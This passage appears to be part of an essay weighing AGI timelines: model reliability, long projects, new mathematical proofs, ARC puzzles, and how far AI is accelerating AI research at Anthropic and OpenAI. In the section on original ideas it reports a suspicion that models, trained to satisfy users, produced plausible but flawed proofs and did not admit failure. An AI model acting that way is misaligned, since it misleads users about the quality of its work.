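Demski also points out that bigger models usually need less data to learn the same thing. He compares current models to a parrot that has studied the whole internet and can repeat textbook examples, but has too small a brain to apply them to new cases. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* cites an estimate of 1.8 trillion connections for GPT-4, against about 100 trillion in the brain. If size is the problem, developers only have to pay for bigger models. However, the same essay raises the question of how the smaller network can remember so many more facts than any person. It may store them in a shallow form that makes them harder to use, in which case a bigger network might mostly remember more facts.

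### Long projects

A plan for a large project contains many smaller plans. A historian writing a book has to visit an archive, and first has to get permission to use it. A letter found there may then change the argument of the whole book. Researchers call this hierarchical planning, and LeCun and the sceptic both regard it as an unsolved problem.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives two reasons why it might be hard to train models to carry out long projects. If developers tell a model only whether an attempt succeeded, each attempt provides about one bit of information. That is fine when an attempt takes a minute, but learning is slow when it takes a month. Dividing a project into short tasks also has a drawback. A programmer who finishes one part of a program understands the rest a little better, but an AI agent that forgets everything after each task loses that benefit. The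 first difficulty is perhaps more about money than time, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and models work faster than people.

By September 2026 models could work on a single problem for many hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved one open mathematical problem after 15 hours and another after 16. Epoch AI had given it a to-do list, a memory and the ability to delegate work to other agents, all of which are additions to existing models. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI reported in September that roughly 10,000 agents had spent 88 hours on a problem about fluid motion and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

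These agents had a fixed goal from the start, and a computer could check whether they had reached it. The historian has neither advantage. So the results are good evidence that models can persist and divide up work, but weaker evidence that they can revise the aim of a project halfway through.

### Reliability

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars for about five years, thinks people underestimate the distance between a demonstration and a product. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he recalled that Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving vehicle in 1986. Waymo didn't open its driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and at first only around Phoenix. Karpathy counts reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine and 99% is two. In his experience, each extra nine takes about as much work as the last, and Tesla gained two or three while he was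 there. He put AGI about ten years away. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also compared language models with self-driving cars in 2023, and said that if the models disappointed economically, unreliability would be the most likely reason.

A simple model shows how much each extra nine of reliability matters. If an AI gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ.

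| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Each extra nine of reliability lets a model handle tasks ten times as long. If Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same amount of work, steady work should make task length grow exponentially, as METR's time horizons have. Their 200-fold growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 would correspond to about 2.3 nines in three years, somewhat faster than the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla. His comparison is therefore less discouraging than it sounds if AGI needs only a few more nines.

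But the model overestimates the AI's reliability on shorter tasks. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a system that completed 12-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of almost four hours 80% of the time. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 70 minutes, so the system evidently fails at some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

Driving is also unusually unforgiving of mistakes. A lawyer can read an AI's draft before sending it, but a wrong turn of the steering wheel can cause a crash before anyone has reviewed it. Karpathy thinks serious software is closer to driving than people suppose, since a single bug can expose the personal data of millions.

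When a computer can check the results, developers can already work around a model's unreliability by letting it try several times and keeping only what passes. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved some problems in only one attempt out of three, but a proof-checking program rejected the failures, so the proofs it accepted were reliable. Most work has no such checker, and people save much less time when they have to check everything themselves.

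### Original ideas

Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important ability language models lack is arriving at ideas for themselves, including ideas other people have already had. A small child works out what a chair is largely on her own and only then learns the word for it. He thinks language models mostly copy the idea together with the word.

Demski thinks the models have a little of this ability. He cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could then sometimes write the function's code, which it had never seen. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model already had the necessary concepts and had merely attached a new label to them.

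Even without much originality, a model might be able to draw every conclusion that follows from combining what people already know. Demski thinks this would be enough to make it better than every human expert at answering questions. In mid-2025, though, the models he used were far from able to do this. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he typically got a plausible argument with a basic error, usually a step that assumed the conclusion. Newer versions made the same kind of error, but it was harder to spot. He suspected that training had pushed the models so hard to satisfy the user that they produced clever arguments instead of admitting they had failed. Late that year, the sceptic asked why billions of prompts a day hadn't produced a single correct new idea in any scientific field.

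### New proofs in mathematics

There was good reason to doubt claims to the contrary. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, GPT-5 had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, hadn't known about.

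Seven months later the claims were much stronger. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Finding the ten results cost about $2,000 in total, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People helped write up the results. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the unit-distance result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

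The best independent evidence comes from a test that Epoch AI then ran. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Epoch AI also made extra attempts with Astra, many of them with bigger budgets, which brought the total to five.

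| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, and 172 attempts at the other problems produced nothing. Epoch AI concludes that such breakthroughs are "real but still fairly uncommon". The test may understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Formalising the 18-page unit-distance proof, for example, took 1.2 million lines.

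These five solutions show that models now have the abilities that Demski and the sceptic found missing. A proof checker rejects false steps, however plausibly they are written. The models' training data also ended before any solutions to these problems were known. A forgotten paper might still have contained a solution, as happened in 2025, but that is less likely for problems this prominent. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

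OpenAI's most spectacular claims have had less outside checking. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced that its agents had proved that the smooth flow of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof, but International Business Times reported in the days after the announcement that nobody had independently verified the result. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians also alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the proof relied on other people's unpublished ideas, it would be weaker evidence of what the agents could think of themselves.

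On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, which came from giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. A Lean proof confirms the logic, but not that a result is new or important. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected fourteen others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half the results had come out without full verification. So the release probably contains a great many correct new theorems, but mathematicians will need a long time to find out how many.

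It is unclear whether any of this work contains the kind of new concept that Benson-Tilsen asked for. Byrnes says mathematicians seem to agree that language models haven't yet come up with useful new ways of framing problems. In June 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described a future in which people keep the creative parts of mathematics and AI does most of the technical work, according to Willison (2026). But mathematicians have started to build on what the models find. Will Brian had failed several times to prove a conjecture that he and Paul Larson published in 2019. After an AI solved it, he planned to publish the solution, possibly with further work prompted by the AI's ideas, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. A proof can contain an important idea that nobody recognises for years, and few people have had time to study the October papers.

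### LeCun's table and the ARC puzzles

Some earlier predictions of what language models couldn't do have failed more clearly. In a 2022 interview, LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Aschenbrenner noted that, a year later, GPT-4 could handle this kind of reasoning easily. LeCun underestimated how much physics a model can learn from text, but this doesn't refute his wider argument about world models, because answering questions about objects is much easier than physically handling them.

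The ARC puzzles took longer. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published them in 2019 to test how well a system learns from very few examples. Each puzzle shows some pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024. That December, o3 reached 76%, or 88% with far more computation. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

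In August 2025, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* used the models' trouble with such puzzles as evidence that they don't really learn from examples in a prompt, but only recall what they had already learned. Models no longer have that trouble with the original puzzles, so those puzzles no longer support the claim. But part of the improvement came from practice, because OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public puzzles, which the foundation provides for that purpose.

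ARC Prize released a third version of its test in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of them, while the best model at launch scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context window.

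That difference is relevant to Byrnes's argument because the same model took both tests. Better management of its context made up most of what it lacked, so it didn't need to change its weights, at least to learn the rules of a small game. The result may not extend to linear algebra, which has many more ideas that depend on each other, or to a career, which has more still.

### Did the easiest obstacles to test fall first?

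Predictions that language models would fail at the pushed table, the ARC puzzles and new proofs all turned out to be wrong. The table took about a year, as did the proofs, counting from Demski's complaint, and the original ARC puzzles took between five and seven years. Continual learning and originality may not go the same way, because these examples are famous partly for how badly the predictions failed. Driverless cars have progressed much more slowly, and GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing memories.

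The obstacles that models overcame could also all be tested with short, clear problems whose answers were easy to check, so developers could see exactly where a model failed and train it to do better. Nobody has an easy way to check whether a new concept will prove fruitful, or whether an assistant has better judgement after a year in an office.

OpenAI's October papers fit this account well. Many of the proofs passed a computer check, but in the Information Age article one senior mathematician says that a paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A program can score proofs millions of times during training, but only a patient expert can judge whether an explanation is good. If developers could improve every ability equally easily, the explanations should have improved along with the proofs.

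This is a reason to expect uneven progress, but not necessarily a long wait, because researchers can sometimes turn a vague ability into a test. The third ARC test, for example, measured a simple form of learning how an unfamiliar world works, which sounds as hard to measure as good judgement. The best score on the standard software rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. Continual learning looks like the next ability that might improve this way. Developers could give a model a year of simulated office work and compare its last month with its first, although each trial would be slow and expensive. Originality is harder to test, since even mathematicians may need years to decide whether a concept was worth having.

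Byrnes's linear-algebra experiment would test both abilities at once. If a model trained without any linear algebra could learn the subject from textbooks and then extend it, his argument would be seriously weakened. Failure would be strong evidence that notes and long context windows can't replace changes to the weights. A company would have to pay for a large training run and deliberately leave some of the most useful mathematics out of its training data.

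## Whether language models speed up the research that remains

People did almost all the research in the seventy years that led to GPT-4. Language models now write most of Anthropic's code, and thousands of copies work on its research at the same time. With that help, the remaining route could contain more work than the route to GPT-4 and still take less time. How much time the models save depends on which parts of research they can do and how much the other parts delay the work.

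### Faster tasks and slower projects

Suppose a project takes 100 days. Programming and similar work fills 80 of them, and AI makes that work ten times faster. The other 20 days don't change. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast, although most of the work in it is ten times as fast. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

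Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, k is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole project.

| Share of the work that gets faster | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

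If AI already does 80% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. Making AI another ten times faster at the same tasks would raise that figure only to 4.8, while extending the original tenfold speedup to 95% of the work would raise it to 6.9. So the tasks that AI can't yet do matter more as it improves at the others.

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that each engineer was producing about eight times as much code, but that the real gain in productivity was unclear.

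Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster research goes with eight times as much code, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If research always needed code and other work in the same proportions, eight times as much useful code would mean eight times as much research. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if programming used to take at least seven eighths of the researchers' time. If programming took half their time, they could have used at most twice as much code.

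The rest of the code must therefore be worth less, or be replacing other kinds of work. For example, a team can test ideas that it would once have discussed and rejected. A common formula in economics allows for this substitution by multiplying the two inputs, code and other work, each raised to a power. If both powers are one half, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work makes research √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The same increase in code is therefore compatible with very different speed-ups.

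### Experiments still need chips

Researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, and an AI that programs faster doesn't make the chips faster. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week and its AI agents propose 1,000. If the agents choose which 100 to run no better than people did, the company will make no more discoveries than before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar limit.

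Better judgement can partly make up for this limit. If one experiment in twenty used to lead to an improvement and an AI chooses experiments well enough to raise that to one in ten, the same chips produce twice as many improvements. The agents can also find mistakes before an expensive run starts, or design a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

There is a little evidence that models are improving at such choices. gentic.news summarises a test in which Anthropic compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the human researcher's. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These are the company's own figures, and choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a subject worth years of work. The improvement still matters because faster programming doesn't help with this part of research.

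### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026. Claude examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated each kind of work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

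At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

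According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic admits that companies have no standard way to make such measurements and that using AI to judge work done by AI is risky. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, rightly puts "leads" in quotation marks, because a person still starts and supervises the task.

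The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose AI makes the 26% of the work it leads ten times faster, doubles the speed of another 64%, and leaves 10% unchanged. Research would then be about 2.2 times as fast. If AI instead saved only a tenth of the time on that 64%, research would be about 1.4 times as fast, but the index score would be the same.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours extrapolated the index and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Six months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the tasks that AI takes over first are probably the easiest to hand over.

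### Has progress become faster?

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September the company still reported no sustained doubling in speed.

METR reached a higher figure two months later. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

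The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. thezvi quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By that estimate, Anthropic had made progress in one year that would have taken about two years at the old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which it considers very uncertain, that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If research is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the added speed, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

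Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. Amdahl's law could reconcile the two estimates, because research as a whole would be 1.8 times as fast if AI made a little under half of the necessary work 12 times faster and did not speed up the rest.

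But the polls are too weak to support that calculation. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge how much time the tools save.

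The benchmark figure is also open to doubt. The tests consist of tasks that are easy to check, and METR thinks they may overstate the models' real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year look fast. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included, and thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace.

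Outsiders can't check most of the rest because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

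METR has some independence. It takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though it accepts free use of their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration.

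OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how the company tracks pretraining by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For N tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities q₁ to q_N, it is:

log-perplexity = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_N) / N

Lower values are better, and the value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Pachocki also says that AI is contributing more and more to its own development.

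thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the value hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3. This is consistent with AI speeding up pretraining research. But bigger training runs could produce the same curve, and models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The evidence from Anthropic is stronger because METR could look for the cause.

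### What the models can do by themselves

Most of this acceleration comes from AI helping people. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous research contributed less, though METR saw some signs that it would soon matter more. McCandlish summarizes the findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

OpenAI's account is similar. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

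Independent researchers have tested agents on more open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that hadn't yet been published, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had about the same outcome.

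Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers the question their own paper addressed. The models are also older than the ones METR studied in October. But the failures are informative because the agents could do the engineering. A company with good researchers could have used that engineering and thrown away the agents' conclusions.

In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* why there was so little sign of an intelligence explosion, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But models could save people a lot of time without getting better at completing research projects alone. Flat results are therefore better evidence against models doing research without people than against models helping people do it faster.

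Some problems suit the models much better. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved a combinatorics problem in a few hours, after about thirty rounds of exploration. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on the problem for several weeks. In the new mathematical proofs of 2026, too, the question was already clear and people could recognise an answer.

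### When the help compounds

Better AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI, which could speed up research again. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. A simple formula shows how these two effects compete:

growth rate = c × A^(s − h)

A is the quality of the AI systems, c is a constant, s is how strongly improvements in AI speed up research, and h is how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Progress keeps getting faster if s is larger than h, but slows down if h is larger, even though AI is helping. For example, if a new generation of models doubles the speed of research but makes the next improvement three times as hard, that improvement will take one and a half times as long.

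*From AGI to ASI* calls growth hyperbolic when its rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Mathematically, such growth becomes infinite on a particular date. The paper expects real systems to reach limits long before then, but can't specify them for automated research. METR saw no important bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute for the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. The 12-month period also ends well before the slowdown in computing growth that some forecasters expect around 2030.

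The table shows how different kinds of acceleration would affect the remaining route if research now runs at twice its old speed. The route's length is given in years of work at the old speed.

| Remaining work at the old speed | Speed stays at 2 times | Speed doubles every year up to 5 times | Speed doubles every year without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
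| 20 years | 10 years | 4.5 years | 3 years |
| 60 years | 30 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years |

The limit of five follows from Amdahl's law if AI can never help with a fifth of the work. This limit makes no noticeable difference to a short route but almost triples the time for a long one. So two people who agree about how good AI is at research today can still expect very different dates if they disagree about how much work remains and whether some of it will always go at human speed.

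### Can deep ideas come faster?

Demski thinks AI can speed up all the work that matters. In his view, people don't have to fix every shortcoming of language models, because the models will eventually be good enough to fix the rest.

Automated engineering should then bring new methods sooner. At the pace of the two big changes in method he cites, ten more would take about eighteen years. At twice that pace they would take about nine years, and at five times that pace, less than four.

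Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that giving researchers ten times as much free time wouldn't make deep ideas arrive ten times faster. A tenfold increase would also be hard to get. If AI took over all the programming, someone who now spends 80% of the week on it would have five times as much time to think, and someone who spends half the week on it would have only twice as much. If, for illustration, the number of good ideas grew with the square root of thinking time, five times as much thinking would produce only 2.2 times as many ideas.

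His other objection, that faster work on the wrong programme doesn't help, depends partly on what the companies do next. If research were faster, researchers would learn sooner that a method had reached its limit, and they might then try something else. But language models may keep improving and earning money for many years without becoming AGI, and the companies would then have little reason to change direction.

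Jeannot thinks nobody has yet shown that AI can produce a paradigm shift, and he expects automated research to make scientists' approaches more uniform. He also worries that universities may train fewer doctoral students if an AI can do in hours what a student does in three years. Fewer people would then learn to recognise an important question, the skill Benson-Tilsen thinks is scarcest. That loss would take decades to have much effect, so it matters only if the route to general intelligence is long.

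However, language models might widen the search for new ideas as well as save time. A person can pursue only a few odd ideas in a career, while a company could have thousands of agents try different ones. Benson-Tilsen himself credits evolution's success to a wide search with good feedback. The agents would still need enough compute to test unusual systems at a useful size, and a way to recognise a promising system that performs badly at first. Without those, they would probably spend most of their effort on small improvements to current models.

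How much this matters depends on where past progress came from, and researchers disagree about that too. *From AGI to ASI* attributes the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small improvements, which automated engineering would be well suited to finding. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain they could explain to two changes. If they are right, agents could find thousands of small improvements and still miss the few that matter most.

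METR's finding of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Benson-Tilsen expects AI to do well where feedback is quick, so he could accept it without changing his forecast. The finding is better evidence for Demski's claim that the companies can keep improving the abilities most useful in their own research.

An agent that came up with a training method as important as the Transformer would be much stronger evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view. So would a run of new methods arriving every few months, even if people had thought of them, since it would mean that AI had shortened the time between important ideas. A large drop in the amount of data that models need would also be strong evidence against his view, because he has said he doesn't expect that soon.

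His view would gain support if Claude came to lead most of Anthropic's research and benchmark scores kept rising quickly, while learning on the job and from little data barely improved. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test with newer models would also help, especially with more papers and judges who didn't know which answers came from AI. If the judges still accepted the engineering but rejected the conclusions, faster programming would seem a poor substitute for whatever the agents lacked.
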